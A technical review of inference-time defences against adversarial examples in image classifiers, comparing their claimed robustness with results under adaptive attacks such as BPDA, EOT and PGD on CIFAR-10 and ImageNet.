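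Pictures that the classifier labels more confidently also become easier to attack. Without the defence, a picture with a score of +6 is safe, because the attacker can lower the score only to +1.2. With the defence, the clean picture ends up at +1.2 and is still classified correctly. But the attacker needs to lower the score by only slightly more than 1.2, a quarter of the budget, for the defensive push to take it below zero. The defence therefore raises the score above which a picture is safe from 4.8 to 9.6.

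Real networks are not this symmetrical. An attacked image may sit in a small pocket of the wrong class, where almost any push would move it out, while a clean image may be farther from other classes. This would explain how the Mixup network could keep 61.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 result is closer to the linear case, perhaps because with 100 classes another class is nearly always close by. The IAT network fits the same explanation. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small pushes of any kind, and the targeted variant reduced the IAT network's clean accuracy less and also gave it smaller gains.

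### Which model the attacks targeted

Zhang and Xu describe their tests as white-box, which leaves open whether the attacks accounted for the defence. Several details indicate that the attacks were oblivious, meaning they were computed on the underlying model alone.

The clearest evidence is in the baseline results that Zhang and Xu list for undefended networks, Gaussian noise, random rotation and three earlier defences. These figures are identical, to the decimal, to those in *Mixup Inference* (Pang, Xu and Zhu, 2019), which describes a defence that averages each incoming picture with others. Pang and colleagues label the attacked pictures in their tables of these results "oblivious", and they ran adaptive attacks on their own method in a separate experiment.

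Zhang and Xu used the same attack settings and put their own scores in the same tables. They don't mention attacking their own defence adaptively and the baselines obliviously, which would have made the comparison unfair to their own method. Their formula for a defended input also adds the attacker's perturbation as a fixed term that doesn't respond to the defence. Any attack that took the defence into account should have found that the clean CIFAR-100 pictures were already more damaging than the attacked ones.

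This affects the comparison with adversarial training. When IAT is used without an inference-time defence, PGD on the underlying model attacks the complete system. The Mixup network's 79.8% comes from an attack on only part of its system, so the two figures are not directly comparable, and the difference in attacks favours the Mixup network.

The comparison with the older defences has a similar problem. Each method can trade clean accuracy for robustness, so Pang and colleagues chose settings that kept their own method and the baselines at about the same clean accuracy, 82% to 84% for the Mixup network on CIFAR-10. The clean accuracy of Zhang and Xu's targeted variant was more than 20 points below that range when used alone.

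*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls resistance to an oblivious attacker a bare minimum that doesn't suggest a defence will hold against anything stronger.

### What an adaptive test would need

No adaptive test of Zhang and Xu's method appears to have been published. It is not among the nine defences that Croce and colleagues retested or the 14 others they list. They did test Hedge Defense, a related method that perturbs the input away from all labels at once, and found no clear benefit. The bibliographic database dblp lists Zhang and Xu's paper under another title, *Enhancing Transformation-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples with First-Order Perturbations* (2021), and marks it as withdrawn. The record gives no reason, and a later version of the paper is still online, so readers can infer little about the results from the withdrawal.

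The closest tested case is a defence by Qian and colleagues, which also takes a single gradient step at inference. The step changes a picture into one that a second network, trained to tell clean pictures from attacked ones, scores as more natural. Qian and colleagues reported 65.07% robust accuracy against attacks transferred from other models. Croce and colleagues attacked the whole system by computing gradients through the extra step, and measured 12.6%, compared with 7.7% for the underlying model without the step. Because this defence uses a specially trained network and a different objective, we can't use the result to predict a figure for Zhang and Xu's method, but it shows that a one-step defence can lose most of its reported robustness to a fairly standard attack.

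The first test for Zhang and Xu's method needs no gradients. The evaluator runs the defence on each clean picture and on a version attacked without accounting for the defence, and counts the picture as robust only if the network classifies both correctly. Even this test would give a lower figure than the published ones for the Mixup network on CIFAR-100, and it would supply the missing clean accuracy for the combination with cropping.

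The evaluator then needs a gradient through the defence, but the defence obfuscates that gradient in two ways. The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps, so it shatters the gradient. The random labels, and the random crops if the defence uses them, make the gradient stochastic.

The shattered gradient has a simple workaround. Because the sign function is flat, ordinary software treats the defensive perturbation as a constant and returns the gradient of the network at the corrected picture. BPDA makes the same approximation when it treats the defence as if it did nothing. The approximation ignores how the perturbation changes with the picture, so a careful evaluator would also try computing gradients with a steep but smooth curve in place of the sign function.

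The two-class example suggests that an evaluation can also miss a successful attack. At a starting score of +2, the defended classifier is already wrong, but a standard attack would keep lowering the score. Once the score drops below zero, the prediction flips, the defence pushes the other way and the classifier becomes right again. An attack that returns only its last picture would then be recorded as a failure, even though its starting picture fooled the classifier. The evaluator should keep the most damaging picture found at any step, and start some runs from the clean picture and others from random points nearby.

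To handle the defense's randomness, the evaluator can first fix the labels and crops and confirm that the attack works, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises. The evaluator can then restore the randomness and average gradients over many draws. Croce and colleagues also recommend black-box attacks and testing the defense on adversarial images made against the underlying model. As in the retest of SODEF, these should include images that raised the underlying model's loss without causing a misclassification.

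Such a test would take a modest amount of computation, roughly one and a half times as much as training the Mixup network once. With 200 attack steps, 20 random draws per step and about 12 passes through the network per draw, testing 1,000 pictures would take about 48 million passes. Zhang and Xu trained each network for 200 rounds on 50,000 pictures, which is about 30 million passes if each training step on a picture counts as three.

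## Random transformations and Mixup Inference under adaptive attack

Zhang and Xu combined their defensive perturbations with three older inference-time defences: random cropping, random resizing and padding, and Mixup Inference, which blends each picture with others. When other researchers ran adaptive attacks on these three older defences, almost all the robustness each had seemed to add disappeared.

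### Cropping, compression and quilting

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five ways of changing an ImageNet picture before a network classifies it:

- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels from a 224 × 224 picture, enlarges each to full size and averages the network's predictions.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of eight levels.
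- JPEG compression discards fine detail.
- Total variance minimization keeps a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the rest of the picture as smoothly as possible.
- Image quilting replaces small patches of the picture with similar ones from a library of a million patches cut from clean photographs.

For total variance minimization, the rebuilt picture z is the one that minimizes

‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

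M is 1 for the pixels the defence keeps and 0 for the others, so the first term holds z close to the original only at the kept pixels. TV(z) sums the differences between neighbouring rows and columns. A small, jagged perturbation increases TV, so the minimization tends to smooth it away.

Cropping was used because it changes the position and scale of a perturbation, and quilting because the resulting picture contains only pixels that the attacker never touched (although the attacker can still influence which patches the defence picks). Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation should be random and have no usable derivative, so that an attacker who knew about it would still struggle. They considered it a disadvantage of adversarially trained networks that an attacker can differentiate them.

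They did not test that argument. Their "gray-box" attacker had the network's weights but did not know about the transformation, which makes the attack oblivious. Against this attacker, cropping at inference kept accuracy at 40% to 60%, when the network's maximum was 76%. They also tested an adversarially trained network, which scored 5.07% against an iterative version of FGSM, while cropping scored 43.89%. But that network had trained only on one-step attacks, and it had no transformation hidden from the attacker.

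Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the best oblivious result, an accuracy of over 60% when the perturbation's ℓ2 length was 1% of the picture's. They then attacked each transformation with BPDA, EOT or both, depending on what stood in the way of the gradient:

| Transformation | Obstacle | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Random | EOT |
| Bit-depth reduction, JPEG | No useful derivative | BPDA |
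| Total variance minimization, quilting | Both | BPDA and EOT |

The simplest form of BPDA was enough to defeat bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. With the same small perturbation budget, accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0%. The attacks were targeted, which is harder than causing any mistake, and always produced the chosen wrong label.

### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposes the second defence, which enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and places it at a random position on a black 331 × 331 background. An image of width r can go in (332 − r)² positions, which gives 12,528 patterns across all sizes. The defence needs no retraining. On a set of clean images that all the networks had classified correctly without the defence, they still classified 97% to 99%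 correctly with it.

Xie and colleagues expected it to work because iterative attacks fit their perturbations closely to one network and one exact picture. They tested an attacker who ignored the defence, one who assumed a single fixed pattern, and one who attacked 21 fixed patterns together. DeepFool and C&W in the table are iterative attacks that look for the smallest change that alters the label. These are the accuracies for Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network:

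| Attack | Defence ignored | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| C&W | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The scores in the last column are much lower, which suggests that an attack covering more patterns would lower them further. Xie and colleagues stopped at 21 patterns because they considered an attack on all 12,528 "computationally impossible" and thought it "may not even converge".

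An attacker can succeed without going through all the patterns. Athalye and colleagues used EOT with new random patterns at every step, so the perturbation had to work on patterns in general. They found that the 21-pattern attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns. With EOT, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten draws.

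A smaller experiment by Xie and colleagues shows how strong this overfitting can be. They allowed only four positions, one pixel apart, and computed attacks on three of them. The C&W attack cut accuracy to 0.8% on those three, but the network still scored 70.2% on the fourth. FGSM's cruder perturbations transferred much better, with accuracy at 34.5% on the three positions and 38.8% on the fourth. So a one-pixel shift can undo a perturbation fitted to known positions, but not every perturbation of that size.

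The defence also came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition, with a score of 0.924. That entry used an adversarially trained network, which scored 0.773 without the random resizing and padding. The result is evidence that the transformations and adversarial training work well together against attacks not designed for the combination, but it is little evidence on whether the transformations can replace adversarial training.

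### Mixup Inference

Mixup Inference mixes the incoming picture x with a clean picture s:

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)s

Mixup Inference repeats this with many different pictures s and averages the network's outputs. In the version Zhang and Xu used, s always comes from a class other than the one the network predicts for the input x.

The method relies on Mixup training, which taught the network to label blends in proportion to their parts. Suppose that λ is 0.6 and that an attack has made a CIFAR-10 network call a frog a cat. The defence then blends the picture only with images from the other nine classes. If the network handled blends perfectly, and ignoring the perturbation's effect, the average output would be about 0.64 for frog (0.6 from the picture itself and a ninth of the remaining 0.4) and zero for cat. The attacker has to overcome that gap with a weaker perturbation, because blending shrinks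 a change of 8/255 to 4.8/255. The attacker also did not compute the perturbation for these blends. Pang and colleagues argued that this randomness is harder to attack than noise or cropping, because the blends lie far from the original picture.

Under 200 steps of untargeted PGD on CIFAR-10, with an oblivious attacker (one who does not account for the defence), Mixup Inference raised the accuracy of the adversarially trained IAT network from 42.5% to 63.3%. It raised the accuracy of the ordinary Mixup network from 3.1% to only 18.3%, well below the 42.5% that IAT reached without it. Mixup Inference was therefore far from replacing adversarial training even before it was tested against stronger attacks.

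Pang and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, which left the IAT network at roughly 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious because an attack that accounts for the defence should usually do much better than one that ignores it. They found that the published code made several complete perturbations, each for different mixing images, and then averaged them. Averaging ineffective perturbations is unlikely to produce an effective one, and they partly cancel where they push a pixel in opposite directions.

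Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the whole blending procedure at every step, using new images to mix in each time. Fifty steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 43.9%, only 1.4 points above the IAT network's accuracy without the defence. They thought more steps or restarts would probably lower it further. They attacked only the IAT version, so there is no figure for the ordinary Mixup network.

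### The wider record

These three defences were typical of their time. Athalye and colleagues found that seven ICLR 2018 defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks reduced four of them to 0% accuracy and two others to 5% and 9%. The seventh, which they tested only on handwritten digits, kept 55%.

The other two defences in their case study did not obfuscate gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and the other, a variant that needs less computation, kept 15% at about half that budget. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its developers had claimed.

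Adding a defence to adversarial training sometimes made a network less robust. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Its inventors adversarially trained a network on this encoding and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone. The network had been trained against too weak an attack, so it had never learned to resist a strong one.

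By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included some adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018. Even so, most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke gave no improvement over an undefended network. One of the thirteen, ME-Net, drops random pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest, much like total variance minimization. Its inventors had attacked it with BPDA but had not averaged over the random pixel choices. Averaging over 40 of them cut accuracy from 35% to 15%, and from 50% to 32% for an adversarially trained version. Adversarial training without ME-Net gives the same kind of network over 40%.

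Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to cover different ideas, so the study can't tell us what share of all defences would fail.

### Can the attacker do without knowing the random draw?

The attacks above worked even though nobody can know in advance which crop or padding a network will use. Defenders have cited this unpredictability as the reason randomness protects a network.

An attacker may not need to know which transformation the defender uses, because an attack computed against one can also work against another. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, computed attacks on a CIFAR-10 network as if it were defended by random Laplace noise, then tried them on other defences. With a defence that reduces colour depth, accuracy was 93.01% under an ordinary attack and 23.35% under this one. With Gaussian noise, it fell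 from 92.53% to 23.80%. The paper measures perturbations by ℓ2 distance, so these figures aren't comparable with scores at 8/255.

Randomness can also help an attacker who is allowed several tries. If a defence makes one random draw per prediction and an image fools the network on 30% of draws, submitting it ten times gives a 97% chance of at least one wrong answer. Averaging over many draws, as most of these defences do, reduces the problem.

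Guo and colleagues, who invented the quilting defence, told Athalye and colleagues that it might be stronger if the attacker didn't know the exact details of the quilting. That may be true, but it is a much weaker claim. It also fits poorly with their original paper, in which they criticized other defences for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works.

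### Does the attack cost too much?

Randomness does make attacks require more computation, though Xie and colleagues were wrong that an attack on their defence would be impossible. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner measured this increase in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022). Their defence applies a random sequence of transformations, drawn from a pool of 33, to many copies of a picture and averages the outputs. They tuned its settings to make it as robust as possible.

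Part of the extra cost comes from noisy gradients. For an idealized smooth, convex problem, the attacker's error after T steps shrinks in proportion to

1/T + σ/√T

Here σ measures how much the gradient varies from draw to draw. Without randomness, σ is zero and doubling the number of steps halves the error. Randomness soon makes the second term dominate, and halving the error then takes four times as many steps. The attack by Sitawarin and colleagues needed over a thousand steps before it stopped improving, whereas ten are usually nearly enough for an ordinary network. At ten draws per step, the attack computes more than 10,000 gradients per picture.

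To reduce the noise, they averaged the network's raw scores before computing the loss and changed how gradients flow through the network. They also added momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The effect was large on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at a budget of 16/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13% | 85.46% |
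| Standard EOT attack | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| Improved attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

The defence had almost no robustness, but on Imagenette the standard EOT attack alone would have made it look about twice as robust as adversarial training, which scored 37.10%.

BPDA can mislead in the same way. Sitawarin and colleagues retested BaRT, an earlier defence built from random transformations. Its accuracy under attack was 52.32% when they approximated the transformations with small trained networks, as BaRT's inventors had. It fell to 36.49% when they treated the transformations as doing nothing, and to 25.24% when they used exact gradients wherever these exist. The small networks could move information by only about ten pixels, so they could not approximate a crop.

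Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence does not become more robust just because finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. This seems right for attackers who need only a few pictures. The extra computation matters more to people who have to test thousands of pictures, and to developers who want to combine randomness with adversarial training. Sitawarin and colleagues tried that combination with 50 attack steps per picture. It raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 29.91% to 41.30%, still below the 45% to 47% that adversarial training achieved without randomness. On Imagenette it reached only 8.68%, and they did not try training with a thousand steps because they thought it would take too much computation.

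The 29.91% on CIFAR-10 is still a real gain for a network with no adversarial training, which would otherwise score zero. However, its clean accuracy fell by 14 points, about as much as that of the adversarially trained networks in the same comparison.

### What this means for the combined defences

The scores for the older defences in Zhang and Xu's tables are weak evidence of their true robustness. Mixup Inference, for instance, added about 21 points to the IAT network's score under an oblivious attack but only 1.4 under an adaptive one. Whatever an older defence contributes to the score of a combination could also disappear under an adaptive attack.

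That doesn't mean the combinations are broken. An attack on cropping combined with defensive perturbations has to defeat both with a single change to the image, within the same budget. The cropping also differs from the version that Athalye and colleagues attacked, since Zhang and Xu took crops 22 to 30 pixels wide from CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images. Tramèr and colleagues say that breaking a defence does not show that its techniques are worthless. On CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and colleagues found that a combination of random transformations kept some robustness under a strong attack.

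However, there is reason to doubt that combining defences would help much. Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues both cite earlier work that found combinations of weak defences were also weak. Tramèr and colleagues saw this again in EMPIR, a defence in which three networks vote. A simple attack on the average of the networks' outputs cut EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5%.

Under targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, adding defensive perturbations to Mixup Inference lowered the IAT network's accuracy by 1.6 to 2.9 points. Zhang and Xu suggest this may be because blending shrinks the defensive perturbation as well as the attack.

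An attacker would not need new tools either. Random crops combined with defensive perturbations present the same two obstacles as quilting, and attacks on quilting overcame both by combining BPDA and EOT.

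## Hedge Defense and the anti-adversary layer

No adaptive test of Zhang and Xu's method seems to exist, but Croce and colleagues tested two closely related methods. Both use the network's own gradients to compute a correction for each incoming picture. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) introduced Hedge Defense, which attacks every label at once. *Combating Adversaries with Anti-adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) introduced the anti-adversary layer, which makes the network more confident in the label it has already chosen. In the retest, neither method clearly improved on its underlying model.

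### Attacking every label at once

Wu and colleagues noticed that attacked pictures are also sensitive to perturbation. On a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with TRADES, the black-box attack Square succeeded on 40.55% of pictures. Adding random noise to the attacked pictures reduced its success rate to 32.21%. Noise did almost nothing against PGD, so they looked for a more effective perturbation.

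For an incoming picture x, Hedge Defense looks for the change δ that solves

max over δ of Σ_c L(θ, x + δ, c), with every entry of δ between −ε_d and ε_d

Here c runs over all C labels, and ε_d is the defender's own limit, normally 8/255. The defence starts from a random point within that limit and takes 20 PGD steps of 4/255. The network then classifies the result.

Raising the loss for every label sounds self-defeating, since one of those labels is correct. But probabilities add up to one, so the network can't make every label less likely. The total loss grows when a few labels take probability from the rest. If each of ten labels has a probability of 10%, the losses add up to 23.0. If one label has 91% and the others have 1% each, they add up to 41.5. In general,

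Σ_c L = −Σ_c log p_c = C · KL(u ‖ p) + C · log C

where p is the network's prediction and u is the uniform prediction, which gives every label the same probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from u. The last term is constant, so maximizing the total loss is the same as pushing the prediction as far from uniform as possible. Wu and colleagues also tried maximizing the divergence directly and got the same accuracy.

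### The opposite direction from Zhang and Xu's targeted steps

The gradient shows which labels gain from this. If zₖ is again the network's score for label k, then

∇ₓ Σ_c L = Σₖ (C · pₖ − 1) · ∇ₓzₖ

The defence therefore raises the score of every label whose probability is above 1/C, and lowers the scores of the others. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 10%. If the network is almost certain of one label, c, only that label is above the threshold, and the gradient becomes

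Σ_{i≠c} (∇ₓz_c − ∇ₓzᵢ)

On a confident prediction, Hedge Defense pushes towards the predicted label c. Zhang and Xu's targeted steps add up to roughly the reverse, because each raises another label's score at the expense of c. Their untargeted variant pushes in the same direction as Hedge Defense. The match isn't exact, since Zhang and Xu take the sign of each label's gradient before adding them up, while Hedge Defense adds the gradients first.

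Wu and colleagues also reversed their method, changing pictures to push the network's prediction towards uniform. This works as an attack and doesn't require the correct label. It cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.78% to 21.06%, and a TRADES-trained network's from 84.92% to 79.97%. Zhang and Xu's targeted variant is roughly a one-step version of this attack, which helps explain why the variant lowered accuracy on clean pictures so much, especially for the network without adversarial training.

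### Results on robust and ordinary networks

The best-known result for Hedge Defense comes from the WideResNet-70-16 that held the CIFAR-10 record in 2020. Wu and colleagues raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.16% to 72.66%, at a cost of half a point of clean accuracy. They also tested an ordinary network. All the attacks in this table ignored the defence:

| Attack | Robust network | Robust network, Hedge Defense | Ordinary network | Ordinary network, random noise | Ordinary network, Hedge Defense |
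|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.10% | 90.62% | 94.78% | 91.32% | 91.50% |
| PGD | 69.16% | 71.43% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FAB | 66.70% | 82.28% | 0.04% | 84.37% | 84.29% |
| Square | 71.76% | 83.30% | 0.39% | 56.41% | 56.37% |
| AutoAttack | 66.16% | 72.66% | 0.00% | 1.20% | 1.25% |
| Worst of nine attacks | 66.15% | 68.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Even on the robust network, the gain shrinks from 6.5 points under AutoAttack to 2.5 when an image counts as robust only if it withstands all nine attacks. Plain PGD lowered the defended network's accuracy more than AutoAttack did, although AutoAttack is normally stronger. Croce and colleagues suspect that AutoAttack again returned clean images whenever it failed to fool the underlying model.

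On the ordinary network, Hedge Defense did no better than random noise. Both left accuracy at zero under PGD and at about 1% under AutoAttack. The 84% accuracy under FAB reflects a weakness in the attack, which stops just across the decision boundary, where almost any further change can move the picture back. Square has a similar weakness because it stops searching at its first success. PGD goes well past the boundary, where neither noise nor Hedge Defense helps.

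Another version attacks one randomly chosen label at each step. With it, the ordinary network had a robust accuracy of about 1/C under PGD, where C is the number of classes. On CIFAR-10 this is 10%, the same as guessing.

### Why Hedge Defense needs adversarial training

Wu and colleagues don't present Hedge Defense as a substitute for adversarial training. The method relies on the loss for the correct label changing more slowly than the losses for wrong labels as the image changes. They argue that adversarial training produces this difference by flattening the loss for the correct label around each training image. When the defense then attacks all labels at once, it mostly affects the wrong ones.

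The Hedge Defense paper illustrates this with a two-class model in which a picture is a single number x, and its true class depends on whether x is above or below zero. On each side of zero, the score of the true class changes slowly and the score of the false class changes quickly. The learned classifier has a small error, so it switches labels at ζ instead of zero. An attack can move a positive picture into the gap between zero and ζ, where the classifier mislabels it. The slopes in the gap are still those of the positive side, so Hedge Defense follows the steeper slope away from zero and pushes the picture back past ζ. If the true class had the steeper slope, the defence would push in the same direction as the attack.

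The illustration leaves out the step that turns scores into probabilities, and that step matters. With two labels, the gradient above becomes

(p₁ − p₂) · (∇ₓz₁ − ∇ₓz₂)

With two labels, Hedge Defense's gradient always favours whichever label is ahead. A small step along it can't correct a misclassified image, so any correction has to come from the random start or from changes in the gradient over larger steps. With ten labels, a small step can sometimes help. If an attacked image of a frog gets 50% for cat and 40% for frog, the defence raises both scores, and which rises faster depends on how steeply each score changes with the image. But if the network gives cat 99%, the defence raises that score further.

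Attacks can easily produce confident mistakes. In an illustration by Zhang and Xu, ten-step PGD made a ResNet-50 classify a ship as a car and a frog as a cat, each with 99% probability. Attacks on adversarially trained networks tend to leave the prediction less certain, which would make the mistakes easier for Hedge Defense to correct.

Wu and colleagues found that wrong labels were easier to change than correct ones on a network trained with TRADES. They first used PGD to attack the 8,492 test pictures that the network classified correctly, and it fooled the network on 2,908. They then attacked whatever label the network now gave. This second attack changed the label of 99% of the fooled pictures, but only 46% of the other 5,584.

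However, simply attacking the current label would have lowered accuracy, because the second attack returned 1,928 pictures to the correct label but made 2,551 correct predictions wrong. This fits Zhang and Xu's finding that their perturbations worked worse with several steps than with one. Hedge Defense avoids much of this damage by pushing confident predictions in the opposite direction. On TRADES it raised accuracy under PGD from 55.83% to 58.99%.

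### Hedge Defense under adaptive attack

Wu and colleagues tried two attacks that took the defence into account. The first added a one-step defensive perturbation after each step of the attack, which made the attack much weaker and left accuracy above 80%. The second was essentially BPDA. It lowered the defended accuracy of an adversarially trained network only from 66.38% to 65.78%, still above the 63.17% the network scored without the defence. They concluded that Hedge Defense still works against attackers who know about it.

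But the second attack didn't average over the defence's random starting points. Croce and colleagues rebuilt Hedge Defense from its description, because its code was not public. Their attack averaged gradients over four random starts and used a stronger version of PGD with five restarts. They shortened the defence from 20 steps to five while computing the attack, then tested the attacked pictures on the full 20-step defence.

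| Underlying network | Without the defence | Hedge Defense, oblivious attack | Hedge Defense, worst of oblivious and adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 (2020) | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2019) | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

The defence lowered accuracy by two points on the first network and made almost no difference on the other two. The first network is related to the one that gave the 72.66%, but smaller, and Wu and colleagues had reported 65.70% for it under the worst of their nine attacks.

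A defence can do harm like this when its own perturbation pushes a correctly classified picture across a nearby boundary.

### Raising confidence in the current prediction

The anti-adversary layer first runs the network to get its predicted label, ŷ. It then looks for a change γ that makes this label even more likely:

γ = argmin over γ of L(θ, x + γ, ŷ)

The network's final answer is its prediction for x + γ. An attack usually works by lowering the network's confidence in the correct label, and Alfarra and colleagues wanted to cancel that effect in advance. In most experiments they took two signed gradient steps of size 0.15 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale, with no limit on the total change, so a pixel value can move by up to 0.3. That is more than nine times an attacker's usual budget of 8/255.

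The anti-adversary layer hardly changes clean accuracy, because it raises the network's confidence in a label without changing the label. It does the same with attacked pictures, so if an attack makes the network label a frog as a cat, the layer raises the network's confidence in "cat". The network gives practically every picture the same label with or without the layer, so it has the same adversarial examples either way.

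Alfarra and colleagues tested the layer on ordinary networks with two black-box attacks, Bandits and NES, which estimate gradients from the network's outputs. These are the accuracies when the attacker could submit 10,000 queries per picture:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with the layer | ImageNet | ImageNet with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 93.7% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Bandits | 17.2% | 86.4% | 58.2% | 74.4% |
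| NES | 4.8% | 72.7% | 21.0% | 66.0% |

These results, achieved without adversarial training, appear to be the best for any ordinary network in this comparison of gradient-based defences, but they depend on how the attacks search. Bandits and NES use small changes in the network's confidence to estimate which way to move a picture. With the layer in place, the network's confidence is high almost everywhere, so those changes become too small to guide the attacks to the adversarial examples that still exist.

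Alfarra and colleagues also give a proof that the layer slows down another black-box attack, SimBA, which tries steps in randomly chosen directions. If SimBA takes a step of size ε and the layer steps back by (1 − c)ε, only cε remains. The attack needs more queries if c is between zero and one, and it never succeeds if c is zero or less. The proof assumes that the layer steps along the same direction that SimBA has just tried. It also covers only SimBA's search, so it doesn't rule out an attacker finding the same image another way.

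"Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries" acknowledges that a picture that fools the underlying model also fools the network with the layer, so an attacker who knows the model's inner workings can ignore the layer. The paper considers such an attacker the least realistic kind, because companies that sell access to classifiers often keep those workings secret. That may justify adding the layer as an extra obstacle, but not replacing adversarial training with it. PGD reduces an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 0% accuracy at 8/255, and the same pictures would do so with the layer added, apart from rare rounding effects.

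The anti-adversary layer's highest claimed score came with an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10, whose accuracy under AutoAttack it raised from 60.53% to 79.21%. Croce and colleagues retested the combination with RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted labels and so isn't affected by inflated confidence. With 10,000 queries per image, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the layer. Adversarial images computed on the underlying model lowered both figures to 63.7%. Since AutoAttack had brought the network alone down to 60.5%, the combination's true robust accuracy can hardly be higher than that.

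### The retest of nine defences

Hedge Defense and the anti-adversary layer were two of the nine defences in the 2022 study. Apart from SODEF, ADP, the activation-correcting defence and the one-step method of Qian and colleagues, which earlier sections described, there were three others:

- SOAP, by Shi and colleagues, changes a picture until the network gives similar outputs for two altered versions of it.
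- AID-purifier, by Hwang and colleagues, changes a picture until a second network, which has learned to spot attacks, considers it clean.
- Self-supervised reversal, which Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, proposed, tries to restore natural structure that an attack has disturbed.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, except for activation correction, where it is 2/255. Time is relative to a prediction by the underlying model alone.

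| Defence | Claimed | Retested | Underlying model alone | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Hedge Defense | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Self-supervised reversal | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Qian and colleagues' one-step method | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
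| ADP | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Activation correction | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| SOAP | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

Croce and colleagues could not fully reproduce the 50% for activation correction.

The top five defences were added to adversarially trained networks, so a reader who saw only the claimed figures might credit the defences with robustness that came from the networks' training.

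AID-purifier did help in one case. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it raised accuracy at 12/255 from 10.5% to 29.1%, though a longer attack reduced this to 25.0%. But the underlying model was unusually weak. Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% from standard adversarial training alone.

### An argument that adaptive attacks don't pay

Mao and colleagues gave the most detailed argument that knowing about a defence wouldn't help an attacker. Their method uses a contrastive loss, which is low when a network produces similar internal representations for altered versions of one picture and different representations for different pictures. Attacks on the classifier raise this loss, even though they aren't designed to. The defence lowers it by adjusting the input over 40 steps, and may change each pixel value by up to twice the attacker's limit. Mao and colleagues used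 the method only on networks already adversarially trained.

An attacker could try to avoid the correction by keeping the contrastive loss low from the start. Mao and colleagues modelled this with the objective

L_classification − λ · L_contrastive

where a larger λ puts more effort into hiding from the defence. They varied λ from 0 to 10. As λ grew, the defence repaired less, but the attack also fooled the classifier less often. The attack did the most damage at λ = 0, when it ignored the defence completely, so they used such attacks for their main results.

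The defense's weakness is that an attacker can succeed without keeping the contrastive loss low, as long as the classifier gets the picture wrong after the correction. Croce and colleagues attacked that final classification directly, using BPDA and averaging over 16 random draws. Accuracy fell to 58.4%, one point below the underlying model. With a fixed random draw, it fell to 56.4%.

The test processed 50 images at a time instead of the original 512, which may have weakened the defence. The published code also takes its comparison images from the same batch that the attacker controls. When those images were kept away from the attacker, the defence still did not improve on the underlying model, even against attacks computed on that model alone.

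### Starting from a network with little robustness

The bottom four rows of the table are the most direct evidence on whether such defences can replace adversarial training. Their underlying models had between 0% and 7.7% robust accuracy, so almost all the robustness had to come from the defence. The claimed robust accuracies ranged from 50% to about 70%, which would have been competitive with adversarial training, but three of the four were below 13% in the retest.

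Even the 12.6% isn't a clean case, because Qian and colleagues had trained the underlying network on adversarial examples, although these were designed to fool a second network rather than the classifier itself. The network scored 65.40% under one common attack but only 7.7% under a stronger one. Training had apparently masked its gradients, since adversarial images computed on a different network fooled the defence more often than images computed on this one.

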